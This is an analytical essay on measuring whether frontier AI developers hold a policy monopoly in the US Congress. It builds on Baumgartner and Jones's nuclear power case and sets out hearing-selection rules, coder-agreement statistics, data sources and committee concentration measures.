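# Measuring policy monopoly in AI through hearings, witnesses and venue counts

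## What a policy monopoly is and how Baumgartner and Jones measured one

A policy monopoly exists when a small set of actors controls a policy issue. It rests on an institution that limits who takes part in decisions, and on a widely accepted view of the issue that justifies leaving it to them. Two American political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, developed the idea in a journal article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), and a book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. From the late 1940s, a congressional committee, a federal agency and the nuclear industry ran it with little outside interference, but by the late 1970s they had lost control of it.

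Political scientists already had names for such arrangements, including "iron triangle." Baumgartner and Jones added a way to detect them in public records. They counted the congressional hearings on a subject, the committees that held them and the press articles about it each year for several decades, then compared how the counts changed.

Comparable records now exist for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the policy questions specific to building and releasing them. Critics allege that the companies training these models and a narrow circle around them dominate the policy that governs them. The nuclear case shows the kind of evidence that would support that charge.

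### Subsystems, images and venues

No government can discuss every issue at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe how governments divide the work among policy subsystems. A subsystem consists of the officials, committees, firms, groups and experts who regularly make policy on one issue. This allows thousands of issues to move forward in parallel, out of public view, while Congress as a whole and the president take up a few at a time.

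Baumgartner and colleagues reserve "policy monopoly" for a subsystem that a single interest dominates. A subsystem may also be open, with several interests competing inside it. Communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, so finding that specialists handle an issue is not evidence of a monopoly.

A policy image is the way people commonly understand an issue, combining facts with feeling. The image behind a successful monopoly usually connects to a core political value and is simple enough to explain to anyone. For nuclear power in the 1950s, the image was progress through science. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall the promise at the time that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

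Images also affect who feels entitled to speak. People who regard reactors as a technical matter leave the discussion to engineers, while those who regard them as a cancer risk see no reason for doctors, parents or county officials to stay out of it.

A venue is an institution with authority to take up or decide an issue, such as a congressional committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. Each venue has its own language, participants and limits, so the same complaint can fail in one and succeed in another. For example, a court may focus on whether an agency followed the required procedure, while a farm committee may focus on the effect on growers.

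### How a monopoly lasts and how it ends

In a working policy monopoly, an objection goes to a committee that shares the industry's view, and the committee makes a small adjustment or none. Baumgartner and colleagues call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat. Policy changes slowly as long as people outside the monopoly remain apathetic.

The account of how a policy monopoly ends starts from E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who wrote about the expansion of conflict in 1960. In any dispute, the losing side has a reason to draw in bystanders, and the winning side has a reason to keep the matter private. Bystanders may not split in the same proportions as the original contestants, so involving them can reverse the result.

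In their 1991 article, Baumgartner and Jones described two ways for an issue to move beyond its subsystem. One is issue expansion, in which more and more people mobilise. The other is venue shopping, in which political actors deliberately take the issue to an institution likely to treat them better. Venue shopping doesn't require a mass movement; a lawsuit, for example, needs only a plaintiff and a lawyer.

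In the early 1970s, Minnesota tried to hold the Monticello nuclear plant to stricter radiation limits than the federal ones. The state and its anti-nuclear allies lost when the courts ruled that only the federal agency could set those limits. Opposition kept growing elsewhere, and by 1973 the responsible congressional committee had scheduled public hearings on reactor safety in response.

Image and venue act on each other. A new image draws in new participants, who bring in institutions that had stayed away, and those institutions publicize the new image further. Through this positive feedback, a modest change sets off larger ones. Baumgartner and Jones used the term "subsystem collapse" for organisational changes that "enable interests not generally supportive of the involved industry to intrude" in critical ways. They added that collapse comes in degrees, so the measures should give a position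 on a scale rather than a yes or no.

The general theory, called punctuated equilibrium, is that policy stays nearly stable for long periods, broken by short bursts of large change. Federal crime policy is an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime and justice all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three increases was the primary cause. Data like these can show that a burst happened and roughly when, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it.

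When a burst of public attention fades, the institutions created during it remain, so a few years of interest can shape an issue for decades.

Attention can also build a monopoly. The book proposal distinguishes a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism". In a wave of enthusiasm, the public is excited about a new technology, and government creates agencies and committees to promote it. Once the public loses interest, those bodies can become the institutions that protect a monopoly. A surge of hearings on a new technology could therefore belong to either wave, and telling which requires checking what the hearings were about and who spoke.

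### The nuclear power case

Congress created the two governing institutions, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1946. The Commission ran the programme, and from 1954 it was responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian reactors. The Joint Committee, with members from both chambers, oversaw the Commission.

The Joint Committee was unusually powerful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considered it as a possible model for oversight, it had exclusive jurisdiction over bills and other matters on civilian and military nuclear power. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority to legislate. It also had exclusive access to the information used in its highly secretive deliberations. Stanford University's catalogue note *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* lists published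 hearings on nuclear waste, the national laboratories and the health effects of nuclear energy.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) says the Joint Committee was dominant from 1947 to the mid-1970s and describes its relationship with the Commission as symbiotic. Many basic decisions were made behind closed doors, and the public learned of them afterwards. The committee did so much of its work outside formal legislation that no statute ever committed the nation to nuclear power as its main source of electricity. Hearings therefore show only part of a strong monopoly's work, which is a problem for a method that relies on published records.

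**What Baumgartner and Jones counted**

The book covered eight issues across the twentieth century, among them pesticides, smoking and auto safety as well as nuclear power. For press coverage the main sources were the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular magazines, and *The New York Times*. For Congress it was the Congressional Information Service, which publishes an index and abstracts of hearings. The nuclear series recorded, for each year:

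- the number of congressional hearings on civilian nuclear power;
- the number of different committees and subcommittees that held them;
- the tone of the hearings, favourable or critical;
- the number of press articles on the subject;
- the tone of those articles.

Tone here means whether an item treats the issue favourably or critically from the standpoint of those who control it. For an article, the coder asked in effect whether an industry leader would be pleased to see the title. Baumgartner and Jones described their analysis as simple. They plotted trends over time and compared them.

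**The order of events**

In the 1950s the Joint Committee held the hearings, and both the hearings and the press coverage were mostly favourable. Even when a subcommittee examined an alarming subject in 1957, radioactive fallout from weapons tests, the hearings were largely harmonious, with only one or two sharp exchanges between members and witnesses. Those hearings filled 2,216 printed pages, so a long record from one committee is compatible with a monopoly.

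The image changed next, as opposition grew in numbers and strength in the late 1960s and early 1970s and press coverage turned from economic progress towards danger and environmental damage. Baumgartner and colleagues date the start of the monopoly's collapse to when opponents raised these images.

Opponents then changed venue, going to court, to state governments and to the Commission's own licensing proceedings. The Commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors from January 1972 to July 1973. Congress then abolished the Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law review article from the period, examines the criticism that led to the decision and whether the successor agency would better protect the public interest. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, and several committees took its place.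 Under *42 USC 2258*, references to the Joint Committee in law now mean whichever House and Senate committees have jurisdiction over the subject.

Lichter reported in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, a 1983 article, that congressional and regulatory hearings had grown in number and become more critical. He warned against concluding that the decision makers themselves had become as wary of nuclear plants as the general public. The tone of a hearing measures what people said in public, and officials can sit through years of hostile hearings without changing their minds.

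Most of this happened before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that utilities cancelled 40 reactor orders in the four years before the accident and another 61 between the accident and the article's publication. It also cites a poll from just before the accident that found 53 percent in favour of more nuclear plants and 29 percent against. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time.

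These figures are hard to reconcile with part of Baumgartner and Jones's own account. They wrote in their proposal that two decades after 1955 Americans were firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous, but the poll shows a clear majority in favour of building more plants as late as 1979. The image probably changed first in the press and among politically active people, and the monopoly probably lost institutional support before it lost public support. Press tone and venue counts showed the change earlier than opinion polls, which would have been misleading.

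The accident has nevertheless become a popular precedent in discussions of AI. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it made the public much more concerned about safety and led to stricter regulation. The post therefore recommends trying to influence media coverage of AI before any comparable accident. The poll supports the claim about public opinion. But the accident cannot explain why the monopoly broke, because the Commission had been abolished more than four years earlier and the Joint Committee more than one year earlier.

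**How far the case can be trusted**

Economics is the main rival explanation for the nuclear industry's decline. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and reactors cost far more than utilities had planned. Either would have led utilities to cancel orders even if the policy monopoly had been completely secure. Cancelled orders are therefore poor evidence of who controls policy, and they are not among the indicators below.

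The count of committees can also mislead, because part of its later rise was automatic. When Congress abolished a committee with exclusive jurisdiction, other committees had to take over its work. In the same decade, the House gave its subcommittees more independence, which increased the number of bodies able to hold hearings on any subject. To separate a change in nuclear politics from a change in Congress, one needs to compare the count with that for a comparable set of hearings over the same years.

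### What a congressional hearing is and who chooses the witnesses

A hearing is a formal meeting at which a committee or subcommittee of Congress takes testimony. Witnesses normally submit a written statement in advance, summarise it aloud in about five minutes and then answer questions from members in turn. Most hearings are open to the public, and the committee usually publishes a transcript, sometimes long afterwards.

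Some hearings concern a particular bill, while others review an agency's performance, investigate an event or explore a subject. The Senate also holds hearings on the president's nominees. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) say hearings are useful to researchers because they spread information through the institution and are a sign of which issues are receiving attention.

Strict rules decide which committee considers a bill, but a chair has much more freedom to hold hearings on a topic without one. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, an analysis of every hearing on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and drug abuse from 1945 to 1986, starts from this difference. Enterprising chairs use that freedom to claim future jurisdiction over new issues and to push a reluctant rival committee into acting. King (1994), using House Commerce Committee hearings between 1947 and 1990,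 found that committees gain jurisdiction mostly through the gradual build-up of precedents about which bills go where, and rarely through formal rule changes. Hearings without a bill are thus often the first sign that another committee is claiming an issue, and a count restricted to legislation would miss them.

It matters which committee takes up an issue, because a committee whose members want an industry to grow asks different questions from one whose members worry about public health. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through the hearing process and found significant bias in particular committees.

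The chair of the committee or subcommittee decides whether to hold a hearing, on what subject and with whom. In practice, the majority party's staff draw up the witness list and send the invitations. House and Senate rules generally entitle the minority, on request, to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. More commonly, the two parties agree informally that the minority will pick one witness on a panel of three to five. When a federal agency testifies, the agency and the White House strongly influence who appears and what that official says. Committees can compel attendance by subpoena but seldom need to.

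A witness list therefore records whom committee leaders wanted to hear, or wanted others to hear. It contains little information about who asked to testify and wasn't invited. This is useful for studying monopolies because selective invitation is one way an institution limits who takes part. Because committee leaders choose the witnesses, a change of party control can also alter the list without any change in the subsystem.

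### Four indicators

Four indicators follow from the theory and the nuclear case. Hearings, venues and tone come directly from the nuclear series. The fourth, the mix of witnesses by affiliation, comes from the definition of a monopoly, which depends on who takes part. A witness's affiliation is the organisation they speak for or work for, classified by type, such as company, trade association, university or union.

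| Indicator | Under a monopoly | During its breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hearings per year | Low or steady | Rises quickly |
| Number of bodies holding them | One or two hold nearly all | Many, including bodies new to the issue |
| Affiliations of witnesses | Mostly the industry, its partner agency and specialists close to both | Critics, other industries, state officials and affected groups take a growing share |
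| Tone of hearings and press coverage | Mostly favourable to those in control | Increasingly critical |

None of the four measures is reliable alone. Few hearings may mean that a closed group is settling matters privately, or that nobody in Congress cares. The number of hearings may rise because of a wave of enthusiasm, in which case tone should stay favourable and most witnesses should come from the industry and its allies. Many different committees may hold hearings but invite the same few companies.

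Tone needs the most care. Baumgartner and Jones cite drug abuse and child abuse as issues that have long had a negative image and no legitimate defenders. Hearings on them are full of grim testimony, but none of it threatens the people who run the policy. Baumgartner and Jones therefore define tone from the standpoint of those in control. A hearing on the dangers of a technology can be comfortable for its makers if everyone present agrees that the makers are the right people to manage the danger.

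Data from a single year cannot show the order in which a policy monopoly breaks down. In the nuclear case, the image shifted before the main institutions fell, and majority opinion shifted last. Data from 1970 alone would have shown the Joint Committee still in place with its powers intact.

### The question for frontier AI

The suspected monopoly in frontier AI consists of three groups. The first is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second is technical specialists, many of whom work for those companies or used to. The third is a small number of officials and members of Congress who deal with the other two groups.

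The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because Congress has never given one committee exclusive jurisdiction over AI, and on one view AI had no subsystem to monopolise. If some institution limits participation, it must do so by subtler means, such as deciding who is invited to testify or controlling information about the models. The Joint Committee drew part of its strength from controlling information, and frontier developers likewise know things about their own systems that legislators cannot easily find out elsewhere.

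The image is easier to recognise than the institution. If most people see frontier AI as a technical subject that only its builders understand, they have a reason to leave decisions about it to the builders. The question is whether developers, technical specialists and a few officials form a closed group, with an institution that keeps others out and an image that makes their exclusion seem reasonable.

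## Choosing which hearings count as hearings on frontier AI

Researchers who want to count hearings, venues or witnesses have to build their own list of hearings on frontier AI, because Congress doesn't publish one. What they include affects every later result. The witnesses will probably include many educators if most of the hearings are about AI in schools, or many national security specialists if most are about chip exports.

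### What the Comparative Agendas Project offers

Baumgartner and Jones's counting work grew into the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts US government activity by subject, and later into the Comparative Agendas Project, which does the same across countries. The US project's hearings file is the obvious place to start. *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) describes one record for each hearing since 1946, with its date, committee, subcommittee and number of days, and whether it concerned a bill. Coders give each hearing "one and only one content code", so a researcher can add up totals for different subjects without counting any hearing twice.

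The file has no field for witnesses, and it ends too early to include hearings held after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2025, the Comparative Agendas Project's *Datasets* page listed 103,077 records covering 1946 to 2021, with the last year marked as incomplete.

The topic codes are a further problem because the current version of the scheme, 1.1, which dates from August 2022, has no code for AI. *CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) lists all 21 major topics and 220 subtopics. The nearest to AI is 1709, "Computers", which covers the computer industry, internet regulation and cyber security. The US version, the Comparative Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook*, includes computer viruses, social media and cryptocurrency among its examples under 1709. Robotics research goes under 1798, and restrictions on high-technology exports under 1803.

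Coders also classify a hearing by its main policy area and ignore the tool or group of people involved. The Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* gives the example of mental health programmes for returning veterans, which coders put under mental illness. By the same logic, a hearing on AI and the power grid would probably go under electricity, one on copyrighted training data under copyright, and one on AI in classrooms under education. A researcher who pulled every hearing coded 1709 would miss all of these and collect many hearings about hacking and cryptocurrency.

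The data are still useful for baselines. Nuclear energy, for example, has its own code, 801.

### Titles, transcripts or reading

Searching titles for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" is quick, and anyone can repeat it. *Hearings*, a public log, uses a looser version of this method, listing congressional committee meetings from March 2025 to May 2026 with AI in the title or in the committee's name. Of its 40 entries, 25 are hearings with AI in the title. Seven are included only because of the committee's name. These include a hearing on protecting the stone slab industry and one on "court packing", or adding seats to the Supreme Court, which was listed because the House subcommittee on courts also has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The remaining eight are business meetings and sessions on bills, including one where the first bill on the agenda would make daylight saving time permanent.

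Ignoring committee names removes the seven false matches. Omissions are harder to fix, and the log has at least three from 2025 with AI in the title:

- K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, covers a hearing on data centres and electricity on 1 April.
- POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page in a legislative database, covers a hearing on competition on 2 April.
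- The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing on 5 June.

Another law firm's post, Freshfields' *AI on the Hill*, counts six significant hearings in one month, probably April 2025. The log has one business meeting for that month.

Even a complete title search misses hearings whose titles use other words. For example, the House Science Committee Democrats' *Hearings* page lists a hearing from 10 December 2025 on the "Genesis Mission", a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The hearing's title doesn't mention AI.

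The exact search terms matter too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor. It searched for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning" but not their abbreviations. At least 22 of the log's 25 AI titles use "AI", so the same search would find at most three of them.

A transcript search would catch the Genesis Mission hearing, but it would also return far too many hearings on other subjects. One example is a December 2025 hearing on how citizens could contribute to lawmaking, where Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee on modernising Congress that AI tools could help Congress "listen better, learn faster". Witnesses now mention AI in hearings on almost anything, so the search needs a minimum number of mentions, and any minimum is arbitrary.

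Reading each hearing is the most accurate method but also the slowest. It is sometimes necessary because the title is too general. The title of the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a hearing on "the future of artificial intelligence", could fit a hearing on almost any AI subject. The practical approach is to search titles, announcements and written testimony broadly for candidates, then read those hearings and apply a written rule for which ones count.

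### A written rule for frontier AI

A hearing counts as a frontier AI hearing if a main subject is:

- how companies train, test, secure or release general-purpose AI models, including the data they use and the safeguards they add;
- what government should require of those companies, or who is liable when their models cause harm; or
- competition between companies or countries to build the most capable models.

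It doesn't count if the main subject is:

- chips, data centres or electricity;
- deepfakes and other misuse by the people using a tool; or
- the use of AI in a particular setting, such as schools, hospitals, workplaces or government.

A hearing goes on a separate borderline list if it covers both frontier AI and other subjects, or if its announcement is too vague to show what it covers. Researchers can then run later counts with and without that list, and a finding that holds in only one of the two counts is weak.

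Coders decide whether a hearing counts as one on frontier AI from the committee's announcement and the opening statements of the chair and the senior minority member. They should not look at the witness list. If they included a hearing because OpenAI sent someone to testify, this selection rule would inflate developers' share of the witnesses, and the later measure of who testifies would be invalid.

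A first pass over ten hearings, from their titles and the committees' own descriptions, gives these results:

| Date | Chamber and subject | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | House: AI innovation and competition | In | Competition between AI companies |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate: winning the AI race | Borderline | Combines the race to build models with computing capacity |
| 5 June 2025 | House: the federal government in the age of AI | Out | Government use |
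| 16 July 2025 | Senate: the AI industry's use of copyrighted works | In | Training data |
| 16 September 2025 | Senate: AI chatbots | In | Safeguards on released models |
| 17 December 2025 | House: biosecurity, AI and biology | Borderline | Could concern general-purpose models or specialised biology tools |
| 14 January 2026 | House: America's AI Action Plan | Borderline | The plan covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy |
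| 24 February 2026 | House: teaching in the AI age | Out | Schools |
| 29 April 2026 | House: AI and the grid | Out | Electricity |
| 25 June 2026 | House: AI and the Congressional Research Service | Out | Government use |

All ten hearings have AI in the title. Three count as hearings on frontier AI, and the wide list includes six. The ten are test cases rather than a sample, so these proportions don't apply to AI hearings in general.

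The exclusions for government use are the easiest to defend. The House Oversight Committee's summary, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported that witnesses at the June 2025 hearing had urged federal agencies to adopt AI. The Committee on House Administration announced the June 2026 hearing as *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). That hearing concerned the office that does research for members of Congress, and the office's director was the only witness, according to the committee.

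The September 2025 hearing on chatbots is more debatable, because someone could reasonably call it a child safety hearing and leave it out. It is included because the developer decides what a chatbot will say to a distressed teenager, which is a decision about releasing a model.

The exclusion of chip hearings is the most open to dispute, because export controls on advanced chips are one of the main ways the US government influences who can train a frontier model. A researcher who cares most about that influence would want to include hearings on them. A hearing that treats chips as a means of controlling who can build frontier models goes on the borderline list, while one about factory subsidies is excluded.

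The rule also misses some relevant testimony, because witnesses don't keep to the announced subject. K&L Gates describes a spring 2025 hearing on AI in defence at which witnesses warned that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, could create tensions like those of the nuclear arms race. Under the rule, this counts as a hearing on military use and is excluded unless the opening statements raised the same point.

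### Markups, roundtables and field hearings

At a markup, a committee debates, amends and votes on a bill. Markups normally have no panel of outside witnesses, so they don't belong in a count of hearings. A separate list of markups is still useful because it shows which committees are acting on AI as well as discussing it.

The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* excludes markups, business meetings, briefings and roundtables, which sets a precedent for leaving them out. It also excludes subcommittee hearings, but doing the same here would be a serious mistake, because 20 of the 25 AI-titled hearings in the *Hearings* log took place in subcommittees.

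Roundtables are less formal than hearings, but excluding them can leave out important discussions of frontier AI. A House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026 that was closer to the subject of frontier AI than most of the formal hearings that spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Representative Min's website, reports that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential" as members described their fears. Roundtables should be listed separately, as should the closed forums that the Senate held in 2023.

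A field hearing counts like any other because it is a formal hearing, with testimony and a record, held outside Washington. A hearing that runs over several days counts once, as does a hearing that two committees hold together, with both committees recorded. The Comparative Agendas Project treats these cases the same way, which keeps AI counts comparable with its baselines.

### Testing the rule with two coders

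A written rule is only useful if different people reach the same decisions with it. To test this, two coders apply it separately to the same hearings and compare results before discussing them. The percentage of agreement is misleading because two people guessing at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two coders classify 50 candidate hearings, with these invented results:

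| | Coder B: in | Coder B: out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: in** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Coder A: out** | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total** | 18 | 32 | 50 |

They agree on 15 + 27 = 42 hearings, or 84 percent. Coder A puts 40 percent of hearings in and coder B puts 36 percent in. If they decided at random at those rates, they would both choose "in" for 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4 percent of hearings and both choose "out" for 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 52.8 percent. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

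kappa = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, many researchers want a kappa of about 0.8 before they rely on a coding, and treat values between 0.6 and 0.8 as usable with care.

With a score of 0.66, the coders should look at their eight disagreements. If most of them involve competition with China, for example, the rule needs a clearer sentence about China. They should then test the new wording on different hearings, because they will remember discussing the old ones.

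Kappa matters most when few candidates qualify, as will happen after a wide transcript search. Suppose two coders review 50 hearings. Both include one, each includes two more that the other excludes, and both exclude the remaining 45. They agree on 92 percent of the hearings, but kappa is only 0.29. The high percentage comes from the easy exclusions, and the coders agree on only one of the five hearings that either of them counted as frontier AI.

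With a borderline category, the coders can calculate kappa twice, counting borderline hearings first as in and then as out.

### Where to find the hearings

Official transcripts are the best record of hearings but the slowest to appear. *Congressional Hearings*, a page on the government publishing site GovInfo, gives a delay of two months to two years for most hearings and notes that some committees' hearings never appear there. *Committee Hearings*, a guide from the commercial database company ProQuest, gives a usual delay of six months to a year and notes that Congress never publishes some hearings. A count from GovInfo in late 2026 would therefore miss an unknown number of hearings from 2025 and 2026 and would show an apparent decline in the most recent year.

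GovInfo has good search tools. A researcher can search by committee, witness or any word in the text, and can filter out markups.

Committee websites are faster. According to the U.S. Senate's archived guide *How to find committee hearings*, many committees post witnesses' testimony shortly after a hearing. But there are dozens of sites, and their listings can differ. The Democrats on the House Science Committee list the 14 January 2026 hearing as "Advancing America's AI Action Plan", while the *Hearings* log has "Assessing" instead of "Advancing". A program that matched hearings by title would count this one twice, so matching by date and committee is safer.

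Congress.gov, the official legislative site, compiles committee schedules, but its data feed is incomplete. The log draws on that feed, which probably explains some of the log's omissions.

Other databases fill particular gaps:

- *C-QUERI* (2025) has transcripts of 16,130 hearings and lists 69,149 witnesses, but its compilers collected them in April 2022. It can supply a baseline but very little on frontier AI.
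- The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* page lists 3,569 people, some of them from recent AI hearings, without stating which hearings it covers.
- The R Street Institute, a think tank, summarises AI hearings from 2025 by date, committee and focus, which makes a useful cross-check.

Witness lists also need checking. For the 2 April 2025 hearing, POPVOX lists two witnesses, from the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. But the documents on the same page include written questions to four people, so a count based on the list would miss half the panel.

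Even a small project needs more than one source of transcripts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses four hearings, all from one Senate Judiciary series in 2023 and 2024. Two of the transcripts came from Congress.gov, one from GovInfo and one from Tech Policy Press, a news site.

A researcher listing current hearings should start with committee sites, check the list against Congress.gov and at least one independent tracker, and record the list's closing date. GovInfo can provide a final check two years later.

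### How many AI hearings there are

The best yearly series counts witnesses and not hearings. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Assuming the usual three to five witnesses per hearing, its figures imply roughly these numbers of hearings:

| Year | Witnesses at AI hearings | Implied hearings |
|---|---|---|
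| 2017 | 5 | 1–2 |
| 2022 | 18 | 4–6 |
| 2023 | 131 | 26–44 |
| 2025 | 102 | 20–34 |

Stanford HAI doesn't explain alongside these figures how it chose the hearings, so the counts are uncertain. But small differences in the selection rule couldn't explain the sevenfold jump in witnesses between 2022 and 2023, so Congress began paying much more attention to AI in 2023.

Counting hearings by title gives a lower figure for 2025. The log has 12 AI-titled hearings from that year, and adding the three it omits brings the total to 15. This is a minimum, because the log starts in late March and probably has other gaps.

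Far fewer concerned frontier AI. Judged by their titles, four of those 15 hearings count under the rule, five are borderline and six don't count. The four are one on competition, one on copyrighted works and two on chatbots. Stanford HAI's breakdown by subject suggests a similar number. From 2017 to 2025, about a quarter of the witnesses appeared at hearings on general AI governance, its closest category, and a quarter of 20 to 34 hearings is five to nine. The categories don't match exactly, so the agreement may be partly luck, but four to nine frontier AI hearings is a reasonable estimate for 2025. With so few hearings, one chair could noticeably change the year's figure by holding two more.

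For comparison, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a non-profit group, counted 180 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in the same year (*On the Hill in 2025*). That is a much broader subject, but 180 is still far more than the highest estimate for AI as a whole.

The title count can also rise without more attention to frontier AI. The log has 13 hearings with AI in the title for the first four months of 2026, already more than its total for 2025. Six of them belong to one House series, "Building an AI-Ready America", on jobs, training and schools. The rule excludes all six.

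## Counting the institutions active on AI policy

Researchers can measure how far the issue has spread through Congress by recording which committee held each hearing. If one or two committees held nearly all of them, the pattern fits a policy monopoly.

### Four ways to measure spread

The plain count of venues is the number of bodies that held at least one hearing. It is easy to understand, but a committee that held a single hearing adds as much to it as one that held fifty. The other measures use each committee's share of the hearings, written here as s:

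- The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ s². It is 1 when one committee holds every hearing, and it falls as the shares spread.
- The effective number is 1 / Σ s². It gives the number of equally active committees that would produce the same concentration.
- Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, is −Σ (s × ln s), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one committee holds every hearing, and it rises as the shares spread.

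Two invented issues, each with ten hearings and four committees, show how the measures differ:

| | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| First committee | 7 hearings | 3 hearings |
| Second committee | 1 | 3 |
| Third committee | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth committee | 1 | 2 |
| Plain count | 4 | 4 |
| Concentration index | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.37 |

For issue A, the concentration index is 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52, and the effective number is 1 / 0.52 = 1.9. Entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.94, compared with a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39 for four committees. The plain count is four for both issues, although one committee dominates issue A and none dominates issue B.

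Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, used simulations and three real datasets to compare entropy with the effective number. They preferred entropy because the measures based on squared shares are less sensitive and can produce spurious findings.

Suppose one committee holds 90 of 100 hearings and a second holds the other ten. If ten different committees each held one of those ten hearings instead, the concentration index would fall only from 0.82 to 0.81, but entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.56.

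The concentration index shows whether the leading committee still dominates, and entropy gives an earlier sign that newcomers are arriving. Few readers can interpret an entropy of 0.56, so the effective number is the easiest to report.

### What research on committees has found

Committee jurisdictions overlap, so several committees often gather information on similar issues. *Incentives and Competition for Information in Congress* (Lewallen 2012), a study of House energy and environment hearings, cites Baumgartner, Jones and MacLeod (2000) on this overlap. Finding several committees active on AI is therefore weak evidence of an open subsystem, unless the number is higher than is usual for similar issues.

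In *Structure and Opportunity*, Sheingate (2006) tracked congressional attention to biotechnology over 30 years and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones. The effect varied widely, even within one policy area, and depended on how well the issue fitted the existing committees. AI relates in some way to almost every committee's work, so AI hearings would probably spread across many committees even if nobody were challenging the frontier developers.

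Chairs also use hearings without a bill to claim issues from rival committees, although *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* found that jurisdictions also shifted considerably in hearings on bills. The dispute over state AI laws looks like a recent example. In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in its budget package, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September, the House Judiciary Committee's AI subcommittee held a hearing on whether federal law should override state rules. The chair described it as "perhaps the last" before the committee turned to a bill, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. This sequence is consistent with Judiciary trying to claim the issue from Energy and Commerce, although the chair may simply have wanted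 to hear the arguments.

*Advocacy versus Certainty* calculated two indexes of jurisdictional concentration for each issue and year from 1979 to 1993, one from hearings without a bill and one from the committees to which bills were sent. Jurisdiction became more dispersed when committees advanced their claims through hearings and more concentrated when they did so through bills. A researcher who counts only hearings may therefore see more committees involved in an issue while control over legislation narrows.

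A committee can influence other committees without the power to write bills. In 2007 House leaders created a select committee on energy independence and global warming that could hold hearings but could not report or amend legislation. It held 22 hearings that year. Lewallen found that several permanent committees changed their hearing patterns in response. The Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, devoted 26 percent of its hearings to energy and the environment in 2007, compared with an average of 18 percent from 2001 to 2006.

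That comparison overstates the change, because the committee's share had already reached 25 percent in 2006. Democrats also took control of the House in 2007, and their leaders wanted energy legislation. The case supports counting committees without legislative power as venues, but the select committee's effect may have been small.

The House select committee on competition with China is a current equivalent. Freshfields describes its main purpose as investigative. In 2025 the committee published a report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, recommended tighter export controls and wrote to companies asking for information.

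### AI hearings by committee

The counts below start from the 25 AI-titled hearings in the *Hearings* log, minus one for which the log gives no committee. They add 12 that the log misses or that took place after it ends in May 2026:

- Mondaq's *AI Updates* covers early 2025 hearings in the Senate Armed Services Committee and three House committees: Oversight, Judiciary, and Energy and Commerce.
- Freshfields covers a House Education hearing on AI in schools from the same period.
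- Akin Gump covers the September 2025 hearing on state laws and another on AI in finance.
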